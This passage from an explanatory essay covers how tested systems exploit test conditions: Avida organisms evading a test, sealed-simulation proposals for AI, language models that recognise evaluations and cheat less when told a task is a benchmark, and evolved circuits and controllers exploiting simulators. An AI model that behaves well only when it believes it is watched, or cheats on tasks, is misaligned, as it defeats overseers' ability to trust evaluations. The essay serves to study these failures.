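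Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, sees the episode as a real instance of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned about, that an unfriendly AI would behave well during testing because it understood that this was the way to get released. The outcome in Avida was similar, but the organisms had no plan. They descended from ancestors that happened to get through the test. I take the case as evidence that a test can select for behaviour that appears only during the test, but not as evidence that anything will plot against its testers.

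The story is based on Ofria's recollections, and neither account gives the number of generations the organisms took or how far the rates rose. The second round, with the randomised numbers, appears only in the later account. But the logic is easy to check, as the table shows.

The organisms' trick meant nothing outside the simulation because it depended on a few numbers in one program. The biologist Richard Lenski pointed out that Avida's organisms can exist only in its computer language. But Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, calls Avida an instance of evolution rather than a simulation of it. If he is right, what Ofria learned about selection should hold wherever someone repeatedly tests a varied population and removes whatever fails.

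### Whether a simulated world could keep its inhabitants from noticing

The first version of the chamber failed because it differed from the organisms' normal environment and their ancestors had passed through both. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, Jacob Cannell proposes a world whose inhabitants have nothing to compare it with. A community of human-like AIs would grow up inside a simulation, believing they were human. Information would enter the world only when its designers built it, and after that would only flow out.

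Cannell argues that such AIs would have no reason to suspect they were in a simulation. Their vision would develop inside it and adapt to its statistics, so they would not see its graphics as a poor copy of the real world. Designers could also change what the inhabitants know. They could make brains seem more powerful and computers weaker than they really are, so that building an AI, and therefore being one, would seem far-fetched. Even a fantasy world might suffice. The operators could pause and rewind events and read the inhabitants' thoughts as text.

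Cannell directly denies that a simulation must be as capable as its inhabitants, comparing its operators to a small number of guards who control a large prison. Cannell also notes that intelligent people don't generally spend their lives trying to break out of the universe.

Readers of the proposal were not persuaded. One compared it to a group of ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant adult manipulator. Another made the same argument from the viewpoint of a simulation's inhabitant, and was confident of not living in a simulation written by anyone less intelligent. Cannell concedes that the inhabitants would become harder to monitor and more likely to find flaws as they got faster, and that a world with too much knowledge removed would produce AIs less useful for research. He offers the sealed world as one safeguard among several.

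In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, consider a related plan. Developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat. They hope that once deployed in the real world, it will still suspect that it is in a simulation and behave well in case its true makers are watching.

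Yudkowsky and Soares think a capable AI would recognize the real world when it reached it. The real world is big enough to contain an explanation of how the AI came to exist, including the people who made it and far more computing power than it runs on. Its laws are simple and apply to everything, whereas a game has special rules and an AI added separately. The real world also reacts in ways that are very hard to fake. If a superhuman AI makes a clever trade on the stock market, intelligent beings may make a billion trades in response within a day. Operators could not generate those trades, though they could easily generate a billion stupid ones.

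They concede that the AI might still wonder whether our whole universe is a simulation. But it would have no particular reason to think the simulators cared about humans, so this suspicion would not protect anyone.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would recognise the real world on meeting it, which is a serious problem for a plan that needs the AI to remain unsure whether it is in a simulation after deployment. But this does not show that an AI that had never met the real world would recognise a simulation. Cannell's inhabitants could in principle behave sincerely for their whole lives, and that behaviour would be evidence about their character, whatever they learned later. But Cannell would eventually like to promote the best of them into our world, where they would face situations and opportunities that the sealed world never contained.

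Both sides are also arguing about systems that nobody has built. The language models that companies now test are nearly the opposite of Cannell's inhabitants, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, some of it about AI and how people test it.

### Language models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied two new models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz argues that the similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He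 may be right, but that depends on how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, which a count of signs doesn't measure.

The newsletter Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, had already found so much evaluation awareness that it would not treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

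Much of this evidence comes from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI has studied metagaming, its term for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario, and warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in the text. GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so counts based on the text may be too low.

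*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic audit in which an investigator examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the choices changed, or even whether they got better or worse.

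A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards. Given a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

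The newer model looks 23 or 46 percentage points better than the older one, depending on one sentence. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison covers a single environment. Still, there is some further reason for concern, because Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the other environments peralice built to catch cheating, yet it exploited flaws in a task from an ordinary programming benchmark.

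Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and 7% of the time when it does. If it recognises a share r of the tests, its measured rate of cheating is

34(1 − r) + 7r = 34 − 27r

per cent. When r rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the measured rate falls from about 29% to about 18%, although the model is no more honest than before. The real figures are less tidy, because Fable 5.2 may already have recognised some of the tests that carried no label.

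A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that treats the scenario as fiction might do things in it that it would not do to real people.

Test results are still useful. A model that cheats in a test can cheat, and a model that tries a task and succeeds has at least that much ability. But if a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour doesn't show how it will behave elsewhere. More realistic tests should help, as randomised inputs helped Ofria, but they have to keep improving as models get better at telling tests from real use.

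The alternative is to aim for a model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks this of its models in the document describing their intended character. Developers can check for it by running the same task with and without a label, as peralice did. A large difference in behaviour is a clear warning, but a small one is weaker evidence, because a model that also recognises the unlabelled version as a test would behave the same way in both.

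## Circuits evolved in real hardware and robots evolved in crude simulators

Testing every candidate on real equipment avoids the faults of a simulator, because the physics can't be wrong. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex evolved electronic circuits this way. A doctoral student there instead evolved robot controllers in simulators that left out nearly everything.

### A chip that worked where it evolved

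In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson evolved a circuit to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz. Its output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small cells that software can rewire. Each cell performs a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. Each of the 50 candidates in the population was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's cells.

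The task would have been easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit had to distinguish waves whose periods were about 100,000 times as long as the few nanoseconds a cell takes to respond, which many people thought was impossible.

A computer loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. At first, small errors in measuring the waves raised the scores of useless circuits that copied the input to the output, and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson adjusted two constants in the scoring formula until copying scored zero. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages. The run of some 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

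To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells contributed. A few of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he held them constant. He suspected they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers had meant it for digital logic, in which every signal counts as 0 or 1, but its transistors are analogue components, and the evolved circuit used their analogue behaviour.

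Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that the population had been exposed to during evolution. Outside that range, when he heated the chip with a light bulb or opened all the windows on a cool evening, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. This is a milder failure than Lehman and colleagues suggest when they say that the circuit worked only in the temperature conditions of the laboratory. Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

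Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found that a circuit evolved on a modern chip depended more strongly on that individual chip. They evolved the circuit to pulse at a chosen frequency and then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third pulsed at a completely different frequency. This was only one circuit, but the chips themselves clearly differed. A simple hand-designed oscillator ran at 9.4 to 9.9 MHz, depending on the chip.

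### A radio in place of an oscillator

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an evolved circuit that never developed the intended ability. Paul Layzell had built a board on which programmable switches could connect ten transistors in any arrangement. He wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular alternating signal, that would run at 25 kHz without the capacitor oscillators normally use for timing.

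Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so when Layzell rewarded only oscillation, evolution had nothing to build on. He therefore gave credit for a strong output of any kind, even noise. Let a be the average amplitude of the output, f its average frequency, and f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies measured. The score was

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

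where k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly right. If f was 60 Hz or less, the score was just a. Layzell set that limit because mains wiring in Britain hums at 50 Hz, and he didn't want to mistake the hum for oscillation. So he had foreseen that a signal from the surroundings might get into the test, and had blocked the likeliest one.

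The equipment waited 5 milliseconds for its readings to settle and then took 20 samples, 100 microseconds apart, so the test covered 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles of a 25 kHz signal. Ten of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial and were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms.

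These circuits passed because the score didn't depend on where the signal came from, and a signal that wanders over a second can be fairly steady for 2 milliseconds. Suppose a received signal drifts evenly between 20 and 25 kHz during the test. The ratio is then 0.8 and the average frequency is 22.5 kHz, so the circuit scores 72% of the frequency term's maximum. A real oscillator running steadily at 10 kHz scores 40%. These frequencies are made up, but they show how a receiver could outscore a real oscillator that was partway to the goal. A longer test would probably have exposed the fluctuation, and shielding the board would have removed the signal.

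Even circuits that did oscillate could depend on their surroundings. One stopped when someone disconnected a nearby soldering iron from the mains. After the computer reloaded the circuit, it worked with the iron on or off, but only if the switches were set in the original order. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their wiring, and failed when it was unplugged. A simulation of the oscillators did not oscillate, even though it included all the stray capacitance Bird and Layzell expected in the real circuit.

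Bird and Layzell regard the radio as an achievement because evolution had made a new kind of sensor from parts not intended for sensing. They knew of only one earlier device that had developed a sensor this way. In 1958 Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of iron solution, in which metal threads grew between the electrodes, and rewarded useful behaviour with more current. In about half a day he trained the device to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice produce such a sensor, because its programmer has to decide beforehand which influences can reach the circuit.

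They are probably right about ordinary simulators, and anyone who wants evolution to discover unknown uses of physics has good reason to use real hardware. But the same openness makes exploits harder to rule out, because Layzell could not have listed everything in his laboratory that might affect a real circuit, as he could have listed every input to a simulated one.

### The dispute over imitating reality

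Evolution on real equipment is also slow. One team needed 65 hours to run the 100 generations that produced a small robot that could drive around without hitting things. Robots wear out, need power, and have to get back to their starting positions after every trial. Simulators avoid these problems, but a behaviour learned in a simulator may work less well in the real world, a loss that roboticists call the reality gap.

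In *Simulated Reality*, Funes describes a heated dispute over whether simulators were worth using. Opponents argued that reality cannot be imitated, so simulated agents would evolve more slowly than real time, fail on real robots, or both. Supporters replied that simulating some aspects of reality was enough.

Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff made a careful version of the objection in 1996. If behaviour carries over to a real robot only when the simulator is carefully built and checked against measurements, then more complicated robots will need more complicated simulators. Eventually the simulator will run so slowly, or take so long to design, that evolving the robot in reality would have been quicker. This resembles the argument that an environment must match its agents, but here the simulator's physical detail has to increase with the robot's complexity.

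Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, conceded that any simulator models only some features of the world, and models those inaccurately. But a robot's controller doesn't use every feature of the world. If it relies on only a few, the simulator only has to be right about those. The problem is then to stop the controller from relying on the parts of the simulator that are wrong.

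### How a minimal simulation works

In Jakobi's method, the designer first chooses a small set of interactions between the robot and its surroundings, such as how its sensors respond to a nearby wall, that together are enough for the desired behaviour. Jakobi calls this the base set. The designer writes a rough model of the base set, then has to fill the gaps with arbitrary values, because a program can't run with parts of its world undefined. Jakobi calls these values implementation aspects.

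The second step is to vary every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next. A controller's fitness is its average score over several trials. A controller that relies on an aspect having a particular value will score badly in trials where the value is different, so it should lose to one that ignores that aspect.

In the third step, the designer also varies the base set, by about as much as the model might be wrong. Controllers then have to cope with a range of slightly different robots and rooms, which should include the real robot and room.

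Jakobi states that a controller will transfer if it meets two conditions. It must be "base set exclusive", meaning that it depends on nothing outside the base set, and "base set robust", meaning that it can cope with the differences between the modelled interactions and the real ones. This is close to true by definition, since a controller that needs only the modelled features and tolerates the errors in them will work. The claim that needed testing was that random variation forces evolution to produce such controllers.

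The variation has to come between trials, because noise within each trial is not enough. In 1995 Jakobi and two colleagues added more noise to a simulated robot than the real one had, at the same level in every trial. The controllers evolved to use the noise and failed badly on the real robot. Controllers can come to depend on noise that is always present, as they can on any other constant feature of the simulated world. Domain randomisation, a later method in robot learning, varies a simulator's properties for much the same reason.

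### A maze with no junction and a room with disco lights

Jakobi's first test used a Khepera, a round robot about 6 cm across with eight infrared sensors. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on its left or right, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. To do this it had to remember which side the light had been on.

The simulator was about 300 lines of code with two small tables of numbers, and it contained no T-junction. Jakobi had noticed that the robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in a T-maze their readings are the same as in a plain corridor. He therefore simulated one corridor, and when the robot had gone far enough, the program turned it 90 degrees and put it in the middle of another. The robot then had a wall in front of it and space on both sides, as at a real junction, but it also had a solid wall behind it, where the real maze has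 an opening. The sensors facing that stretch of wall returned high values in some trials and low or random ones in others, so a successful controller had to ignore them. The corridors' width, the first corridor's length, the robot's starting angle, and the response of its wheels and sensors also changed from trial to trial.

About 1,000 generations took four hours to simulate on a workstation, while the same trials would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi loaded one evolved controller onto a real Khepera robot and ran it 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned the right way every time, even in the 11 cm corridor, which was narrower than any in the simulator.

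The second test can be partly compared with evolution in reality. The robot was a camera that motors moved around a small black arena as if it were on wheels. A triangle and a square of white paper were on one wall, and the robot had to go to the triangle. Other Sussex researchers had already evolved controllers for this task on the real machine in about 36 hours. These controllers succeeded about 80% of the time under suitable lighting, but failed if someone opened the blinds. When the laboratory then hung up lamps that flashed at different rates, the controllers failed completely.

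Jakobi left the lamps out of his simulator. On the camera's brightness scale of 0 to 15, black wall nearly always read 0 to 13 and white paper 14 or 15, whatever the lamps were doing. The simulator kept to those two ranges and made everything else unreliable. Values within a range flickered over time in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed fixed in others. The floor and ceiling could have any brightness, so the robot gained nothing by looking at them. Jakobi also varied the tilt of the camera's mirror, the positions of the shapes' corners and the robot's momentum, because the real machine was badly aligned and its motors were unreliable.

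After nearly 6,000 generations, or 12 hours of computing, he tested one controller on the real robot under the disco lights. It reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. In three of the five failures the robot ran out of time, in another Jakobi was standing in front of the lamps, and in the fifth the robot drove into a wall for no apparent reason.

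Each of these impressive results comes from a single evolved controller. The trials show that two controllers were reliable, but they are weaker evidence of how often the method produces one. The comparison with the 80% is also imperfect, because Jakobi used a different type of neural network from the earlier team's. He had first tried their type in his simulator, but run after run failed to evolve a reliable controller. The change of design may therefore explain part of his success. Nobody had yet evolved a controller on the real machine that could cope with the disco lights, but he doesn't say how hard anyone had tried.

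### What the designer has to know

A minimal simulation needs little computing, but its designer must understand the task. Designers had to realise that most of a T-maze registers as corridor on a short-range sensor, and that wall and paper stay distinguishable under flashing lights. If the designer leaves out an interaction that the behaviour needs, no good controller can evolve.

The designer also has to find the implementation aspects, which Jakobi admits can be subtle. Suppose a real sensor gives readings somewhere between 0 and 13. If the simulator always returns 7, a controller may come to depend on the 7. Controllers can exploit any arbitrary choice that the designer overlooks. The designer also has to include enough variation to keep controllers from relying on the simulator's errors, but not so much that no controllers evolve.

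Still, this is easier than predicting exploits. Jakobi had to know which parts of his simulator he had made up, but not how evolution might exploit them, because varying a made-up part defeats any trick that depends on it. So he could close most loopholes without finding them first, contrary to the assumption behind the matching argument.

A minimal simulation limits evolution to what the designer has put there, so it could never have produced Layzell's radio. Jakobi acknowledges this limitation and gives Thompson's chip as a beautiful example of what evolution can do with the whole of reality.

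Jakobi replied to Matarić and Cliff that the difficulty of building a minimal simulation depends on the complexity of the base set, not of the robot or its behaviour. For example, a robot could follow a long series of lights through a large maze with hardly any added complexity in the simulator. He had also evolved controllers that made a real eight-legged robot walk and back away from obstacles. But some tasks have a complicated base set. Folding laundry depends on how cloth bends and slips, so the designer can't treat that as an arbitrary detail. Jakobi thought it was too early to say whether the interactions that future robots needed would be simple enough.

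The reality gap was still there twenty years later. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) report in *20 Years of Reality Gap* that their team tried three physics engines, the programs that calculate how simulated bodies move, and that none noticeably improved accuracy. They doubt that any simulator will ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to cross the gap easily.

Their solution relies less on the designer's insight. A learning program compares a few trials on the real robot, perhaps 20, with the same behaviours in the simulator, and learns to predict which kinds of behaviour the simulator reproduces accurately. Evolution then favours behaviours that score well and that the program predicts will transfer to the real robot. On a four-legged robot, the scores of the resulting gaits differed by less than 10% between simulator and reality, compared with more than 100% for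 the gait that scored best in the simulator.

### The same remedy for real chips

Thompson proposed much the same remedy for his chip as Jakobi did for simulators. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could score well only by working on all of them. According to Whitley and colleagues, he later created such a set of conditions and called it the Evolvatron. In one experiment of this kind he also supplied a clock signal, which the circuits did not have to use. The circuit that evolved used the clock, and it behaved the same in an ordinary digital simulation as it did in hardware. It did not depend on the peculiarities of a single chip, though the clock may have helped as much as the varied conditions.

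Full physical detail was neither sufficient nor necessary for evolving behaviour that also worked in other settings. Layzell's circuits evolved in real hardware, with all the detail there is, and his score still rewarded a circuit that acted as a radio. Jakobi's robot had never encountered a T-junction in its simulator, yet it took the correct turn at a real one 60 times out of 60. The simulator did have to be roughly right about the few things the robot used, such as how its sensors responded to a wall.

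## Simulators learned from data and corrected during training

Jakobi had to decide in advance which features of the world his robots would need. A designer can skip that step by recording what happens in an environment and training a neural network to predict it. Researchers call such a network a world model when they use it as a simulator. The network learns its rules from the recordings, so nobody knows beforehand which of them are wrong.

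### Learning Doom without playing it

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a player for the video game Doom entirely inside a network's imitation of the game. In their scenario, monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the player dodges by moving left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved when the player averages more than 750 over 100 consecutive games.

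They first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random, and used the recordings to train two of the system's three components. The vision component, V, compresses each frame of the game into 64 numbers. The memory component, M, uses those numbers and the player's latest move to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player is about to die. M also has a hidden state, a set of internal numbers that it updates at every step to keep track of things like a fireball in flight.

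The third component, the controller C, chooses the moves. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which determines whether the player goes left, right or stays put. An evolutionary algorithm set the weights, scoring each candidate by its average survival time over 16 games.

C trained without the real game because M can run on its own output. M predicts a frame, C responds with a move, and M predicts the next frame from that frame and move. M's imitation of the game was rough. Walls stopped the player and fireballs flew in sensible directions, but M couldn't track how many monsters there were.

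In early experiments, C found a way of moving that, in some games, kept the monsters from firing a single shot. When a fireball did start to form, C moved in a way that made it disappear. No such trick exists in real Doom, but in M a fireball is only a pattern of numbers that the player's moves help change.

Ha and Schmidhuber also gave C the numbers in M's hidden state, because a network that predicts the future holds useful information about it. Of C's 1,088 inputs, 1,024 came from the hidden state and only 64 from the picture. They compare this to letting a player see all the internal memory of a game engine. Evolution could therefore tune C to respond to the earliest signs of a fireball with whichever moves happened to suppress it. Unlike Gallego's programs, C could not write to the memory directly and could influence it only through ordinary moves. This explanation is plausible, but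 Ha and Schmidhuber did not test it by training a Doom player without access to the hidden state.

M had about 1.7 million parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the controller that exploited it. As with Avida's organisms, the controller was tiny, and the search that produced it found the exploit.

### Why a more random game taught more

Ha and Schmidhuber made the exploits harder to use by adding randomness. M gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and the program picks one at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the pick is. If M gives one outcome r times the probability of another, the program is r^(1/τ) times as likely to pick it. A low temperature therefore makes the most likely outcome nearly certain, and a high one makes unlikely outcomes more common.

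Suppose M gives a monster a 1% chance of firing at each step. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance falls to about 1 in 9,800, so most full-length games would contain no shots. At 0.1, the monster would practically never fire. The chance rises to 1.8% at 1.15 and 2.8% at 1.3. The 1% is made up, but the pattern fits the results when Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

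| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.1 the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Nearly every controller would have scored close to the maximum, so selection did not favor those that could dodge. The controller that evolved there did slightly worse in real Doom than a player moving at random.

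More randomness lowered the score inside the model partly because the game became harder. Fireballs appeared more often and flew less predictably, and sometimes the player died by chance. The randomness also made the exploits unreliable, because a sequence of moves that suppresses a fireball works only if M responds as expected. Controllers that could dodge therefore survived longest, and dodging also works in the real game. At 1.15 the controller scored higher in the real game than in training, since real fireballs were easier to avoid. At 1.30 the model was so difficult that evolution made less progress, although the resulting controller's scores varied much less from game to game.

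If Ha and Schmidhuber had chosen a controller by its score inside the model, they would have picked the one in the table that played real Doom worst. They could find the best temperature only by testing the controllers in the real game.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

A simulator can also go on changing after training has begun. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University demonstrated this with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Its software did not know how the parts of its body fitted together. It found out by repeating a loop:

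1. The robot makes a movement, at first a random one, and records how its body tilts.
2. An evolutionary search produces 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in roughly the same way.
3. A second search looks for the movement on which the 15 bodies disagree most.
4. The robot performs that movement, and the program returns to step 2 with the new measurement.

Suppose one simulated body has a short left leg and another has a short right leg. If the robot raises both legs equally, the two simulations may predict the same tilt, so the trial can't distinguish between them. If the robot leans to the left, they predict different tilts, and a single trial can rule one out. In step 3, the program looks for places where a simulator may be wrong. An optimiser would find exploits in the same places, but here the program uses them to repair the simulator.

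After 16 movements, the program took the most accurate body and evolved a way of walking for it in simulation. The real robot then tried that way of walking. The program found the right arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs. Two versions that chose their movements at random found it in 7 and 8 runs, with the same number of movements and about as much computing.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program started again from its best model and adjusted the model's limb sizes. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and the program's estimates were off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the two random versions. The program used the corrected model to evolve a new gait, and the robot could move forward again.

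According to Scientific American, earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of movements to recover from an injury by trial and error. Bongard said that a planetary rover that tried this "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

More than half of the runs ended with the wrong model of the body, and the walking tests used the best model from 30 runs. The robot walked forwards, but not as far as the model predicted, probably because friction is hard to simulate. The researchers had also narrowed the search considerably. Before the damage, the program tried only flat arrangements of eight limbs, and afterwards it varied only the limbs' sizes. If a motor had weakened instead, no setting of the model would have been correct.

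### Learning where a simulator is wrong

Another group left the faults in its simulator and steered evolution away from them. This method produced the four-legged gaits that performed almost equally well in the simulator and on the robot. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) explain it with unusually complete evidence in *Crossing the Reality Gap*. Only two numbers determined their robot's gait, so they could cover the whole range of possible gaits with 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in the simulator.

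The simulator had four separate regions of fast gaits, but the real robot seemed to have only one, which overlapped with just one of the four. Evolution in the simulator therefore tended to end up in the wrong region. Over ten runs, the best gait from each run covered an average of 1,294 mm in ten seconds in the simulator, but only 411 mm on the real robot. Yet many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both. The simulator was good enough for walking as long as evolution stayed in the region where the simulator was accurate.

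The program used how far the robot went in simulation, how high its body was on average and which way it faced at the end to predict which gaits would transfer to the real robot. Every 20 generations the program picked the gait least like the others, ran it on the real robot and used the result to improve its predictions. A whole run needed only about ten real trials.

Predicting a simulator's failures can be much easier than repairing them. In many simulators, robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. Correcting this requires a better theory of contact, but a program can learn to predict that the simulation will be inaccurate for any gait in which the body rises above a certain height. Mouret and colleagues also complain that Jakobi gave no general method for deciding what to mask with noise, and that this is especially hard to decide for walking robots.

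The drawback is that evolution gives up some good behaviour. The method did not find the fastest possible gait, which covered about 1,500 mm in reality, but the gaits it found were better on the real robot than those from any of the alternatives, including evolution on the robot itself with 20 trials. A gait with two adjustable numbers is an easy case, though, and ten trials would provide much less information about a robot with many different ways of moving.

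### Simulators that spread through a swarm

In *The Distributed Co-Evolution of an Embodied Simulator and Controller*, O'Dowd, Winfield and Studley evolved simulators as well as controllers. Ten small wheeled robots searched an arena for virtual food and carried it to a nest. Each had an onboard simulator with one of three settings: a lamp at the nest, a lamp opposite the nest, or no lamp. Each robot evolved controllers in its simulator, used the best one for a minute of real foraging, and broadcast its setting and real score to any robot within 20 cm. It then adopted the most successful setting it had on record, with a random change.

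A simulator's setting spread if the controllers evolved with it collected a lot of real food. The simulators were therefore not the controllers' opponents, unlike in the usual kind of co-evolution, where each of two populations is selected for how it does against the other.

When the lamp was at the nest, the swarm settled on the right setting and foraged about as well as robots with a hand-chosen controller that always headed for the light. When the lamp was opposite the nest, the swarm mostly ignored it and did little better than searching at random. A hand-chosen controller that moved away from the light did very well in the same arena, so the swarm would have foraged better with that setting. O'Dowd and colleagues suggest that this setting was harder to find because "away from the light" is a vaguer direction than "towards the light".

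In some runs, the researchers moved the lamp halfway through, and the swarm kept the old simulator setting for about seven minutes. Robots that had learned to avoid the light could gather at the wrong end of the arena, while those that had adapted foraged at the other end, too far away to pass on what worked. Even in these good conditions, the simulators had only three possible settings, all chosen by the researchers.

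### Domain randomisation and the robot hand

The methods described so far either bring a simulator closer to reality or keep evolution to cases where the simulator and reality agree. Domain randomisation instead trains an agent in many different simulations, in the hope that reality will be no more unfamiliar to the agent than each new simulation was. As in Jakobi's simulations, properties such as friction, weight and lighting change at random between trials.

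*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's work on a five-fingered robot hand. The team trained a network on computer-generated images to estimate a cube's orientation. Randomisation raised the network's average error on simulated images from 4 to 6.5 degrees, but cut its error on real images from 129 to 7.8 degrees.

In ordinary domain randomisation, engineers fix the range of each property before training and, like Jakobi, can choose too little or too much variation. OpenAI previously spent months adjusting its ranges by hand and checking the results on the robot.

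Akkaya and colleagues automated this. Training began in a single simulation, set to match measurements of the real hand. Their program repeatedly chose one property, set it to the upper or lower end of its current range, varied the other properties at random and tested the agent. If the agent's average score was above a high threshold, the program widened the range at that end, and if it was below a low threshold, the program narrowed it. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is 9.8), and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

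They first tested the method on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested position after another. The table gives the average number of positions reached in a row, with a maximum of 50.

| How the ranges were set | In the simulator | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, after 15 hours | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatically, after 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
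| Automatically, after 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, longest and largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two agents that trained for 14 days used the same computing power and scored almost the same in the simulator, but on the real hand one did about five times as well as the other. Although the real scores come from only ten trials each, the gap is large. The manually set ranges were also at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had tuned them for an earlier version of the hand. An agent that had averaged 18.8 on the old equipment scored only 4.0 on the new.

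For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software calculated which faces to turn, and the hand had to turn them without dropping the cube. A full solution took 43 successful steps in a row, so a hand that gets each step right 96% of the time would finish about one attempt in six. The best agent completed half of the sequence in 60% of its ten trials and all of it in 20%. Agents trained with the hand-set ranges, or with only two weeks of automatic widening, never got halfway. These rates depended on sensors inside the cube. With cameras alone, the best agent completed half of the sequence in 20% of trials and never finished.

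The wider ranges seem to have worked partly because the agent had a memory. No fixed way of moving suits both a light cube and a heavy one, so the agent had to work out the simulation's properties during each trial. Across thousands of simulated trials, its first turn of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than its later ones. When Akkaya and colleagues erased its memory partway through a trial, it slowed down again. This kind of agent can also adjust to the real world as if it were another variation of the simulation.

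The program that widened the ranges had no skill at manipulation and no information about exploits. It kept up with the agent by applying a simple rule to the agent's measured success. But people had decided which properties to vary, and they kept improving the simulator during months of training, so the results can't be credited only to the automatic ranges.

### World models as training grounds in 2025 and 2026

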